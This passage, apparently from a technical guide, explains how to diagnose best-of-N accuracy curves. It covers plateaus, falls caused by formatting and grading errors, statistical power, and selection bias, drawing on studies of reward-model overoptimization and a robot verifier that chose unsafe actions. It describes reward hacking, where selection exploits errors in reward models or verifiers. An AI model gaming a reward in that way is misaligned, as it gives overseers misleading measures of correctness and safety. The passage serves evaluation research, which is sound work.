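| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 58.1 |

The first four models are within a point of each other on best-of-8, but their detection rates differ by a factor of ten. The detection rates are averages over four sources of problems, one of which supplied only seven solutions. Weighting all 521 solutions equally would raise the last figure to 66% but not change the overall pattern.

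Zhang and colleagues also trained three reward models on different kinds of step labels. The model with Monte Carlo labels had the highest best-of-8 accuracy, at 65.9%, followed by those with labels from a language model (65.3%) and from people (64.9%). They ranked in the opposite order at locating errors on ProcessBench, scoring 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5 respectively. A tester who chose among these three by best-of-8 accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that was worst at locating errors. The two rankings are not always opposed, since a fourth model, trained on a smaller Monte Carlo dataset, was the worst on both measures.

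In four of the process reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. That step usually contains the answer, so these models may have been scoring answers more than reasoning. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting best-of-N scores inflated. The accuracies are correct, but they are poor evidence that a model checks each step.

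None of these figures show how the quality of reasoning changes with N. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this by grading the same selected solutions twice. First a program compared the final answers with the key, and then human annotators read the solutions step by step. The paper counts a solution as a false positive if its answer is right but its reasoning contains a significant gap or error.

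Their main best-of-N test used 90 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with solutions from two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters and a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy generally rose with N under both human and automatic grading, and the gap between the two persisted. If the reward model had increasingly picked lucky answers, accuracy would have levelled off or fallen under human grading while it kept rising under automatic grading. They found no such pattern, so for this reward model the rise seems to be real, although smaller than it appears under automatic grading.

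Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling more solutions does not effectively reduce false positives, but this depends on how false positives are measured. If automatic accuracy rises from 30% to 40% and human-graded accuracy rises from 22% to 32%, the gap stays at 8 points while the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning falls from 27% to 20%.

At N = 256, false positives were more common on harder benchmarks. They were also more common in solutions from general Llama models than in those from models specialised in mathematics. Even a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of this difference may arise because the annotators counted missing steps as errors, and the large Llama model often skipped steps. A tester using hard problems should still have people read a sample of correct picks at several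 values of N before trusting a steady rise in the curve.

A reward model can also do well because it saw the test problems during training. Yu and colleagues chose a Llama model as their generator partly because researchers suspect that some other open models have seen benchmark problems. The best check for the reward model is to repeat the test on problems written after it was trained.

### A plateau

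When accuracy levels off, the first thing to check is the oracle curve. If accuracy is close to it, the generator's samples contain few correct answers that the reward model misses. If the oracle curve is well above, the reward model is failing to pick correct answers that are in the pool.

Zhang and colleagues' results at N = 8 show how different the two situations are. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 97.1% and the oracle reached 98.1%, so we could learn very little about the reward model from a plateau at that level. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the same reward model reached 47.6% and the oracle 59.6%, which would leave up to 12 points to explain if the curve flattened there.

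The oracle curve can exaggerate this gap because it counts lucky answers. Eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that the oracle had a substantially higher false-positive rate than best-of-N on AIME. The gap between them was large under automatic grading but much smaller under human grading. Some of the correct answers that a reward model appears to miss are therefore ones that a good reward model should not favour.

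If a real gap remains, the mean proxy score helps narrow down the cause. If the proxy score levels off along with accuracy, this suggests that the generator is repeating itself, or that many responses share the top score and the choice among them is random. If the proxy score keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, the reward model is still ranking the top responses, but by something other than correctness.

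Imperfect unit tests produce a plateau of their own. Stroebl and colleagues studied a procedure that draws programs until one passes the original tests and then returns it. For a single task, let $t$ be the chance that a sample is correct and passes, and $f$ the chance that it is wrong and passes. After at most $K$ attempts, the chance of having returned a correct program is

$$\frac{t}{t+f}\Big[1-(1-t-f)^K\Big].$$

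Accuracy rises with $K$ towards $t/(t+f)$, the share of passing programs that are correct. More sampling cannot raise it above that share, because sampling doesn't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that pass.

Stroebl and colleagues estimated the ceiling for many models, drawing at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Weaker models had lower ceilings because more of their programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Several had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so even unlimited sampling would not have matched it. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

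### A downturn caused by a cost

The same paper also reports curves that turn down, but these plot a different quantity. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a reward of 1, charged a cost $c$ for each wrong program that passed, and gave 0 if nothing passed. The expected reward for one task is

$$\frac{t-cf}{t+f}\Big[1-(1-t-f)^K\Big],$$

which moves in only one direction as $K$ grows. The average over tasks can still rise and then fall. Suppose 60% of tasks are easy, with $t = 0.5$ and $f = 0$, and 40% are hard, with $t = 0.01$ and $f = 0.04$. With a cost of 4 per wrong program, the averages are as follows.

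| Attempts allowed | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 54% | 63% | 68% |
| Average reward | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.59 |

The easy tasks are nearly all solved within a few attempts. After that, almost every new program that passes belongs to a hard task and is probably wrong. Accuracy never falls, because it counts a wrong program the same as no program. Reward eventually falls, but only because it gives a wrong program a lower score than no program.

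Stroebl and colleagues give the same explanation for their results on HumanEval, where most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model. With a penalty of 4 for returning a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

These results matter to anyone deciding how long to keep sampling, particularly where a bug could be a security risk. But the downturn does not show that the tests became less reliable as sampling continued. A tester can set the cost to zero and redraw the curve. If the downturn disappears, the cost caused it.

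### A rise and then a fall

A clear fall in accuracy is the strongest sign of reward hacking that the curve can show, but grading errors can also cause one. A grading program usually looks for the final answer in a required format and marks the response wrong if it finds nothing. If the reward model prefers unformatted responses, measured accuracy can therefore fall even when the answers are correct.

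Yu and colleagues' experiments show why this is a realistic concern. In their GSM8K prompt, they told the generator to end with four hash signs followed by the answer. They give two example responses to show what the reward model scores highly.

The first response answers a question about three people's laundry. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond and David, which is 100 pounds. The response calculates David's amount correctly but uses half of David's amount for Raymond instead of half of Sarah's, so it answers 50 pounds. It is long, has numbered steps, and leaves out the hash signs. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000.

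The second response answers a question about hamsters and guinea pigs in a pet shop. It is short, correct and in the required format, but the reward model ranked it 976th out of 1,000. With the caution penalty, it moved to first and the laundry response dropped to 996th.

The responses answer different questions, so they are not directly comparable. Yu and colleagues' appendix has two better examples, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring response to the same question. In one, the high-scoring response treats a monthly interest rate as a yearly one, makes an arithmetic mistake, and arrives at $105 instead of $106. In the other, the high-scoring response counts two-day totals of birds twice and gets an average of 64.29 instead of 40. Both high-scoring responses omit the hash signs, while both low-scoring ones include them and have the right answer.

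All three high-scoring responses would be wrong under any fair grading, so the reward model does make real mistakes. But each is also in the wrong format, so they don't show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from formatting. That remains unsettled because Yu and colleagues list the sampling temperature, token limits and predictor settings, but not the rule their program used to extract answers.

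The same doubt applies to the caution penalty. Yu and colleagues write that it at least filters out responses in the wrong format, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting.

A tester can bound the grading error by counting the selected responses that the grading program cannot read. Suppose measured accuracy falls from 79% at the peak to 71% at the end of the curve, while the share of unreadable responses rises from 3% to 10%. If the program grades every readable response correctly, true accuracy is between 79% and 82% at the peak and between 71% and 81% at the end. These ranges overlap, so true accuracy may not have fallen, and only a second round of grading can show whether it did.

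The second grading rule also needs care. One of Yu and colleagues' low-scoring responses ends with "{106}", apparently copying the curly brackets from the instructions, and a program that requires a digit directly after the hash signs would miss it. A program that searches the whole text for the right answer would be too lenient. It would wrongly mark the laundry response correct, because the number 100 appears there as David's share. Taking the last number in the response would give the right verdict in all these examples, but would fail on a response that ends with a remark about something else.

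Errors in the answer key can also make the curve fall. When the key is wrong on a problem, a good reward model picks the correct answer more often as N grows, and the program marks it wrong. A few such problems will not cause a large fall, but they can matter when the curve is otherwise close to 100%. With too few test problems, the curve can also appear to fall by chance.

### Whether noise explains a fall

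Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Does RLHF Scale?* that some of their curves may have declined because noise was disturbing the reward model. They tested reward models of several sizes on responses from two generators, GLM4-9B-chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy usually improved with more responses, but some curves fell on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Noise alone is a weak explanation, because random errors unrelated to the response don't make accuracy fall as responses are added unless very large errors are common.

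Hou and colleagues' results suggest a gap in the training data for at least one model. Their process reward models had step labels only for mathematics. The 9-billion-parameter version did badly on GPQA, while the 32-billion-parameter version did about as well there as a reward model trained on whole responses. The smaller model's failure is unlikely to be chance because it occurred with both generators, and it is consistent with a small model applying what it learned about mathematics to other subjects.

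GPQA also makes a fall hard to interpret because many right answers are guesses. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model that scored 27.8% on GPQA before reinforcement learning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When the generator is this weak, few of its answers contain sound reasoning, so a reward model that judges reasoning may do no better than picking at random.

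### An immediate fall

If accuracy drops between N = 1 and N = 2, the reward model is already failing on ordinary responses. Suppose a share $p$ of the responses to a problem is correct, and let $w$ be the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one. Best-of-2 succeeds if both responses are correct, or if one is correct and has the higher score, so

$$A(2) - A(1) = p^2 + 2p(1-p)w - p = p(1-p)(2w-1).$$

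Accuracy therefore falls exactly when $w$ is below one half, that is, when the reward model is worse than a coin toss at choosing between a right and a wrong answer.

This can happen because the reward model gives much higher scores to a style that correlates with wrong answers, or with answers the grading program cannot read. A programming mistake is at least as likely. The code might sort the scores in the wrong order, or treat the probability that an answer is wrong as the probability that it is right. It might also format responses differently from the reward model's training data, or cut off long responses before the final answer.

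Running the scoring program on pairs of responses for which the reward model's developers have published scores can help distinguish between these explanations. If the program reproduces those scores, the fault probably lies in the reward model's preferences, and the curve is evidence against using the reward model on these problems at any N. Reversing the scores and redrawing the curve does not help, because accuracy at N = 2 will improve whatever the cause.

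### The checks in order

The six checks below start with those that take the least effort, and they rule out grading errors before the tester draws conclusions about the reward model. All six use the pool that produced the original curve.

1. **Plot the mean proxy score.** It cannot fall as N grows if the program always picks the highest-scoring response, so a falling line means a mistake in the code.

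2. **Count unreadable answers.** The formula for accuracy also gives the share of unreadable picks at each N, if $v_i$ is 1 for an unreadable response and 0 otherwise. Responses that reached the token limit deserve a separate count, because the remedy for them is a higher limit. If the unreadable share is close to zero throughout, formatting cannot explain a large fall. If it rises with N, the tester should regrade those responses before going further.

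3. **Rescore the same pool with another reward model.** If the new curve keeps rising, the pool and the grading are probably sound, and the fault lies in the first reward model's scores.

4. **Split the problems by difficulty.** The share of correct responses in the pool is a convenient measure. The tester should sort the problems using one half of the responses and draw the curves from the other half, so that lucky samples don't affect both.

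5. **Compare the picks at the peak with those at the largest N.** The accuracy formula gives the mean length of the picks if $v_i$ is the number of tokens. It can do the same for features such as headings, numbered steps or a missing answer marker.

6. **Read the picks.** The most useful ones are wrong answers with very high scores on problems where the reward model chose correctly at smaller N.

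The third check works best with a second reward model that has a different base model and different training data, since similar models may make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues' three reward models all produced falling curves on GSM8K. Each may have serious errors, or all three may give higher scores to long explanations in the wrong format. Counting unreadable answers is therefore still necessary when reward models agree.

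A reasoning model, which writes out a long analysis before it answers, can serve as the second scorer without extra training. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes how to prompt such a model to write 1 if a solution is correct or 0 if it is incorrect. The score is the probability the model gives to 1, relative to 0. The model can judge the solution as a whole, each step separately, or both.

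The researchers tested this on seven benchmarks, with 64 responses per problem from each of three generators. Choosing among 8 responses with reasoning models gave results 4.3% to 6.6% better than choosing among 64 with conventional reward models. Using a better scorer was therefore a better use of compute here than generating more responses. Reasoning models take a lot of compute to run on every response, so a tester might rescore a random sample of the pool and compare both scorers on that sample.

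The fourth check is to plot groups of problems separately, because the average can rise and then fall even when no group's curve does. Suppose half the problems are easy, and their accuracy goes from 80% at N = 1 to 95% at N = 8 and stays there. On the hard half, accuracy falls from 30% at N = 1 to 27% at N = 8 and 10% at N = 512. The average rises from 55% to 61% and then drops to 52.5%. Selection lowers accuracy on the hard problems from the start, but this can't be seen in the average. Lowering N for every problem would limit the damage, but a reward model that can judge hard problems would be a better remedy.

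If the picked responses change in length or format between the peak and the largest N, that suggests what the reward model is rewarding, but does not prove that the change causes the errors. Long responses may be more common on hard problems, for example, so the tester should compare picks for the same problems. The tester can also remove unusually long responses from the pool and redraw the curve. If the curve no longer falls after its peak, length or something closely related to it is probably responsible. The new curve describes a different set of responses, so it should not replace the original.

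Reading the outputs often reveals causes that counting failures would miss. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, an error the original tests did not check for. Others could not handle an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. Stroebl and colleagues also note that some tasks do not specify how a program should treat unusual inputs, so a few failures may be due more to the task than to the program.

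Readers should not know a response's score or the N at which it was selected, because either could influence their judgement. Language models can help sort many responses, but the choice of model matters. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was not good enough at detecting faulty reasoning behind correct answers. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute*, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that judged each step several times scored 82.8 on ProcessBench, while Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3. People should still check the cases that decide the result.

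The case for reward hacking is strong if the wrong picks share a feature, the reward model gives high scores to answers with that feature, and the feature becomes more common among the picks as accuracy falls. If the wrong picks have nothing obvious in common, the reward model may score wrong answers less consistently than correct ones, which can also make the curve fall.

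## How many problems are needed

A test needs one or two hundred problems to detect an eight-point fall in accuracy, but about 2,000 to detect a two-point fall. Extra responses to each problem cannot make up for having too few problems.

### Noise from problems and noise from responses

A best-of-N curve varies with the responses the generator happens to write and the problems the tester happens to choose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first kind of variation prediction noise and the second data noise. In one of its examples, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even with no prediction noise, meaning each model always answers a given question the same way, another 100 questions could easily move either score by 5 points, so the 2-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

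A larger pool of responses per problem reduces only the prediction noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the limit for a benchmark where a model's chance of solving each problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Averaging two answers per problem cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. With 500 problems, the standard error would be 2.2 points with one answer per problem and could not fall below 1.3 with more.

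Data noise is hard to see on a best-of-N curve because every point uses the same problems. Wang makes the same criticism of training curves, which plot accuracy on a fixed benchmark as training proceeds. Yu and colleagues' margins don't include data noise because they come from repeating the sampling three times.

### The standard error of a fall

For problem $i$, let $\hat A_i(N)$ be the best-of-N accuracy that the pool formula gives. The height of the curve at N is the mean of these values over $n$ problems, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. If each value is simply 0 or 1, this becomes

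$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 points with 500 problems and 1.1 points with 1,319, the size of the released GSM8K test set. Pool estimates are often fractions such as 0.7, which vary less, so the true figure is usually a little lower.

The $n$ in the formula is the number of problems, not responses. A tester who treated 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems as 512,000 independent observations would get a standard error of 0.06 points, about 30 times too small.

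Suppose accuracy is 80% at the peak and 78% at the largest N. Combining the two standard errors as if the points came from different problems gives 2.6 points for the fall. This is too high, because a set of unusually hard problems lowers both points together and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller recommends working problem by problem instead. For each problem, take $d_i = \hat A_i(N_{\text{final}}) - \hat A_i(N_{\text{peak}})$, and then

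$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n (d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

Suppose 6% of problems turn from right to wrong between the peak and the largest N, 4% turn from wrong to right, and the rest don't change. The mean of $d_i$ is then −0.02 and its variance is $0.10 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$. The standard error of the 2-point fall is 1.4 points with 500 problems and 0.9 with 1,319. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 4.8 points to a rise of 0.8 with 500 problems, and from a fall of 3.7 to a fall of 0.3 with 1,319.

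By Wang's figures, a difference between two typical models on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, must reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing should help at least as much when comparing two values of N on the same best-of-N curve, because they share a generator and a reward model.

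### Detecting a fall of a given size

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, Miller's formula for the number of problems becomes

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the fall. In the example, $n = 7.85 \times 0.0996 / 0.02^2$, or about 1,950. The 1,319 problems of GSM8K would detect the fall only 63% of the time, and 500 problems only 29% of the time.

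The answer depends heavily on how large the fall is, and also on how many problems change in either direction:

| Size of fall | Problems needed if 10% change | Problems needed if 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 8 points | 115 | 240 |

In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

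The pool formula can lower these numbers because it averages over many picks at each N instead of using just one. Suppose that, instead of changing by a full point, 12% of problems drop by half a point (say from 0.9 to 0.4) and 8% rise by half a point. Accuracy still falls by 2 percentage points, but the variance of $d_i$ is only 0.0496, so 970 problems are enough. A pilot run on a hundred or so problems gives a rough estimate of the variance before the full test.

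If the benchmark has a fixed size, the same formula gives the smallest fall it can reliably detect. With 500 problems, of which 10% change outcome, that is about 4 points. A curve could therefore look flat on this benchmark despite a real fall of 2 or 3 points.

### Small sets and related problems

Mathematics contests are popular benchmarks, but they have very few problems. AIME 2024 has 30, so each is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks. The 15-point figure is presumably a range, since the standard deviation on 30 independently answered problems can't exceed 9.1 points, but the scores are still very unstable.

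With one pick per problem, accuracy on a 30-problem AIME set has to fall by at least 20 points to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. If N made no difference, each problem whose result changed would be equally likely to turn wrong or right. Five problems turning wrong and none turning right would then give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, so at least six have to turn wrong to get below 0.05.

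Standard errors are also less reliable on small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 problems, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer problems they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were also too narrow. If a model gets all 30 problems right, the usual interval shrinks to exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 89% to 100%. The paired formula fails in the same way when no problem's result changes between two values of N, because it gives a standard error of zero. For paired comparisons on small sets, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two results.

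Scores on a large benchmark can be as noisy as scores on a small one if its problems are variations on a few originals. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K questions into templates and fills in different names and numbers. A score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

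The standard correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of problems per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for the templates, which gives a factor of 7.7, so the 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. For a fall between two values of N, $\rho$ must be estimated from the differences $d_i$. This $\rho$ may well be smaller, because a template that is hard at one N is usually hard at the other.

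Resampling whole templates can account for this, but it fails when there are few templates. In Qiu's test with ten templates, 95% intervals computed this way contained the true score only 85% of the time. Collecting problems from more sources is safer. Where groups are unavoidable, the Python library *evalci* (2026) has routines for paired and grouped comparisons.

### Why the peak-to-final drop is too large on average

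These calculations assume that the tester chose the two values of N before seeing the results. In practice, the tester usually looks at the finished curve and subtracts the last point from the highest. Noise has probably pushed the highest point up, so the measured drop is too large on average.

The measured drop can't be negative, because the last point is itself a candidate for the peak, and it is zero only if no earlier point is higher. Suppose the true curve is flat, with the same accuracy at all ten values of N from 1 to 512, and the difference between any two measured points has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the errors are normal and equally correlated for every pair of points, the measured drop averages 1.5 points. On a real curve, neighbouring points move together. If the errors build up gradually, one doubling at a time, until the difference between the two ends has a standard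 error of 1.4 points, the average drop is 0.9 points. Either way, a tester with 500 problems should expect to measure a drop of about a point even when true accuracy doesn't fall.

The usual significance test is also unreliable. If a curve is flat and its errors are equally correlated, its peak would be more than 1.96 standard errors above the last point 13% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

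The bias is small when the peak is so sharp that noise doesn't change which point is highest. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated choosing the highest of several noisy measurements and putting an ordinary 90% interval around it. The interval contained the true value 89% of the time when one candidate was clearly best, 78% of the time when its advantage was moderate, and less than 1% of the time when all the candidates were equal. The error is therefore worst on plateaus, where the tester most needs to know whether a small drop is real.

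Leaderboards have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points too high because it was the best of 173 entries. They prove that, for models of equal ability, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that scores were consistently too high when researchers tuned a system and reported the best setting's score on the same data. Repeated selection increases the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that modify themselves and keep the changes that score well on a test set. After 19 rounds, measured improvement exceeded true improvement by an average of 10.8 points with 16 test items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

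### Measuring the drop without the bias

The easiest remedy is to fix both values of N in advance, say 16 and 512, using a published curve or a pilot on other problems. The paired standard error then applies without correction, and every problem counts towards the result. If the true peak is at a different N, the test underestimates the fall but doesn't produce a false one.

If there is no good basis for that choice, the tester can **split the problems**, finding the peak on one half and measuring the drop on the other. In the running example of 500 problems, this leaves 250 for measuring the drop and raises the standard error from 1.4 to 2.0 points. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers much of the lost precision. The split must be between problems, because splitting each problem's responses would leave both halves with the same data noise, and a peak that exists only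 on these particular problems would appear in both.

**Resampling whole problems** gives a standard error without a formula. The tester draws $n$ problems with replacement, keeps each problem's entire curve together, recomputes the fall, and repeats this a few thousand times. This works well for two fixed values of N and a reasonably large set. It doesn't correct the bias from choosing the peak, and the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when several points are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues deal with ties by drawing fewer tasks than the full set, for example 268 of 500. Their method should carry over to the curve as follows:

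1. Draw $m$ of the $n$ problems with replacement and find the N at which this sample peaks.
2. Measure the drop from that N to the largest N, both on this sample and on all the problems, and subtract the second figure from the first.
3. Repeat many times, average the results and multiply by $\sqrt{m/n}$.
4. Subtract this estimate of the bias from the measured drop.

On their leaderboards, this kind of correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.4 to 0.7 points, measured against tasks not used in the ranking.

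A **band for the whole curve** allows for every possible choice of peak. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. When nine earlier points are compared with the last, each difference needs an interval of 2.77 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. In the running example, a drop would have to exceed 3.9 points to count. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes a tighter version, which sets the number of standard errors using the distribution of the largest of several normal errors. A tester can estimate that distribution from the resampled curves, which also accounts for the correlation between neighbouring points.

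In Neufeld and colleagues' simulation, Bonferroni intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. So a band is good for drawing the figure, but a claim about one particular drop is safer if the values of N are fixed in advance or the problems are split.

### A robot study with ten episodes per point

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies best-of-N to a simulated robot. A network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements proposes N short sequences of actions. A verifier predicts where each sequence would lead and scores it for safety and progress, weighted equally. The robot carries out the first five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, then repeats the process.

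The verifier is a physics simulator with errors the researchers added deliberately, not a learned reward model. One version adds random noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, and the other two make the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The results can therefore show how best-of-N behaves with a faulty verifier, but not whether learned reward models have these faults.

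The most striking result, for handing over a soda can, rests on only ten episodes at each N. With noise in the predicted positions, the robot completed the task five times at N = 5 and once at N = 75. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.14. Bowyer and colleagues consider that test too cautious in small samples, and their Bayesian comparison with uniform priors gives a 97% probability that the true completion rate was lower at N = 75.

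Neither figure accounts for how the example was chosen. Khattar and colleagues tested 60 cases with three kinds of error each, giving 180 curves, and they say they picked their examples after seeing the results, because these showed the effect more strongly. If a task's true completion rate were 30% at every N, the number of successes in ten episodes would still fall by at least four between two given values of N about 4% of the time. If only a third of the 180 curves were like this, two or three of them would show such a fall by chance. New runs could test whether the fall is real with few episodes, since 20 to 25 at each N would detect a fall from 50% to 10% about 80% of the time.

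Khattar and colleagues ran more episodes for a group of five tasks that involve simulated human hands. With an over-responsive arm and ten episodes per task, safe completion in this group fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. With 18 episodes per task, it fell from 77% to 64%. The similar drop is encouraging, but it still comes from only five tasks. The verifier's mean score also fell over this range, which can happen here because each choice changes the situations the robot meets later. Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in safe completion alone is not a case of proxy reward rising while true reward falls.

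Across all 60 cases and the three kinds of error, safe completion rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75, and the share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. On average, selecting with a faulty verifier was no worse than not selecting, but it lost much of the benefit of a simulator without the added errors, which reached 49.8% safe completion and 4.5% violations. Comparing only N = 1 and N = 75 could miss a peak in between, but the comparison does not suggest that falls like the soda task's are typical.

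The evidence for reward hacking is better for single decisions. Khattar and colleagues rescored the chosen actions in the accurate simulator. On a frying pan task, the verifier's mean score for the chosen action rose from 0.119 at N = 5 to 0.196 at N = 75, while the accurate score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. These averages should be less noisy than completion rates because they cover many decisions per episode, but the paper gives no intervals for them.

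They also counted missed unsafe choices, where the verifier predicts no violation but the accurate simulator finds one. In 400 episodes for each kind of error, the count rose from 17 at N = 5 to 50 at N = 75 with the under-responsive arm, and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive arm. Increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for several misses in the same episode. They fit the expected mechanism, in which a wider search finds more actions that look safe only because the verifier is wrong.

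With noise in the positions, the count rose from 95 to 161. This comparison had a stronger design because it used the same situations and candidates at every N, but it left out decisions for which no candidate looked safe. There were 268 of these at N = 5 and none at N = 75. Such situations are probably more dangerous than most, so some of the increase may come from including them at larger N.

Khattar and colleagues tested a remedy in which the robot chose actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. They tried four settings for how strongly to favour high scores. For the under-responsive arm, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%, with 600 episodes for each figure. The standard error of that gain could be as high as 2.9 points, and the setting was the best of four on the same cases, so the true gain is probably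 smaller.

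## How many responses per problem are needed

To report accuracy up to a given N, a tester should usually sample at least twice that many responses to each problem, so a curve that runs to N = 512 needs about 1,024 responses per problem. With fewer, the curve may end before accuracy starts to fall, the sample may miss the rare wrong responses that the reward model scores highly, or the last few points may depend largely on chance.

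### Curves that stop too early

The pool formula only works for N up to the pool size, M. Accuracy with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier improved up to N = 400 and then declined, so a test at only N = 8, 32 and 64 would have missed the decline.

Accuracy can also start to fall within the tested range, but by too little to notice. In the earlier example with 40% correct responses and 0.02% top-ranked errors, accuracy is 0.9 points below its peak at N = 64, a drop few tests could detect, and 9.4 points below at N = 512.

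If a share $q$ of the responses to a problem fool the reward model, a pool of $M$ responses contains at least one of them with probability $1-(1-q)^M$. With $q = 0.2\%$, that probability is 12% for a pool of 64 and 87% for a pool of 1,024. A pool without any such response is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. If none of 64 responses fool the reward model, the true share could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% if none of 1,024 do.

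Small pools do not bias the points they can estimate. With 500 problems and pools of 64, about 60 pools would contain a response that fools the reward model, and average accuracy at N = 64 would correctly reflect this. Reward hacking is harder to notice when only some problems are vulnerable. If 25 of the 500 are vulnerable, about three of their pools would contain such a response, and a tester could easily dismiss three bad picks as bad luck. With pools of 1,024, about 22 of the 25 would contain one.

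### Pool sizes in recent papers

Papers that propose a new reward model often test only small values of N. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) train process reward models on automatically generated step labels and compare them by choosing among eight responses. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train theirs using only the correctness of final answers, and test at N = 8, 32 and 64 on MATH-500. With the weakest of three generators, their model's accuracy was 25.0%, 31.2% and 35.4%, respectively. Accuracy was still rising at N = 64, so these results don't show where it might start to fall.

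One of the comparison reward models did get worse with the same generator, falling from 19.0% to 18.4% and then 17.6%, while majority vote improved from 18.2% to 22.8%. The 1.4-point fall is only seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The growing gap between that reward model and majority vote is better evidence that something is wrong with the model.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, study reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They sampled 64 answers per question, graded the selected ones with GPT-4o, and concluded that their training method makes reward models more robust to overoptimization. On one benchmark, selection with an ordinary reward model lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while selection with their version raised it to 44.5. Their results support the conclusion up to N = 64, but the improved reward model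 could still fail at N = 200.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) present a benchmark with 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts. They chose 32 to limit inference compute while still getting a wide enough range of responses, and they note that picking the best of 32 shifts the response distribution about as far as typical reinforcement learning does. Thirty-two responses were enough to reveal overoptimization by many reward models on MBPP+, so a small N can catch the worst failures.

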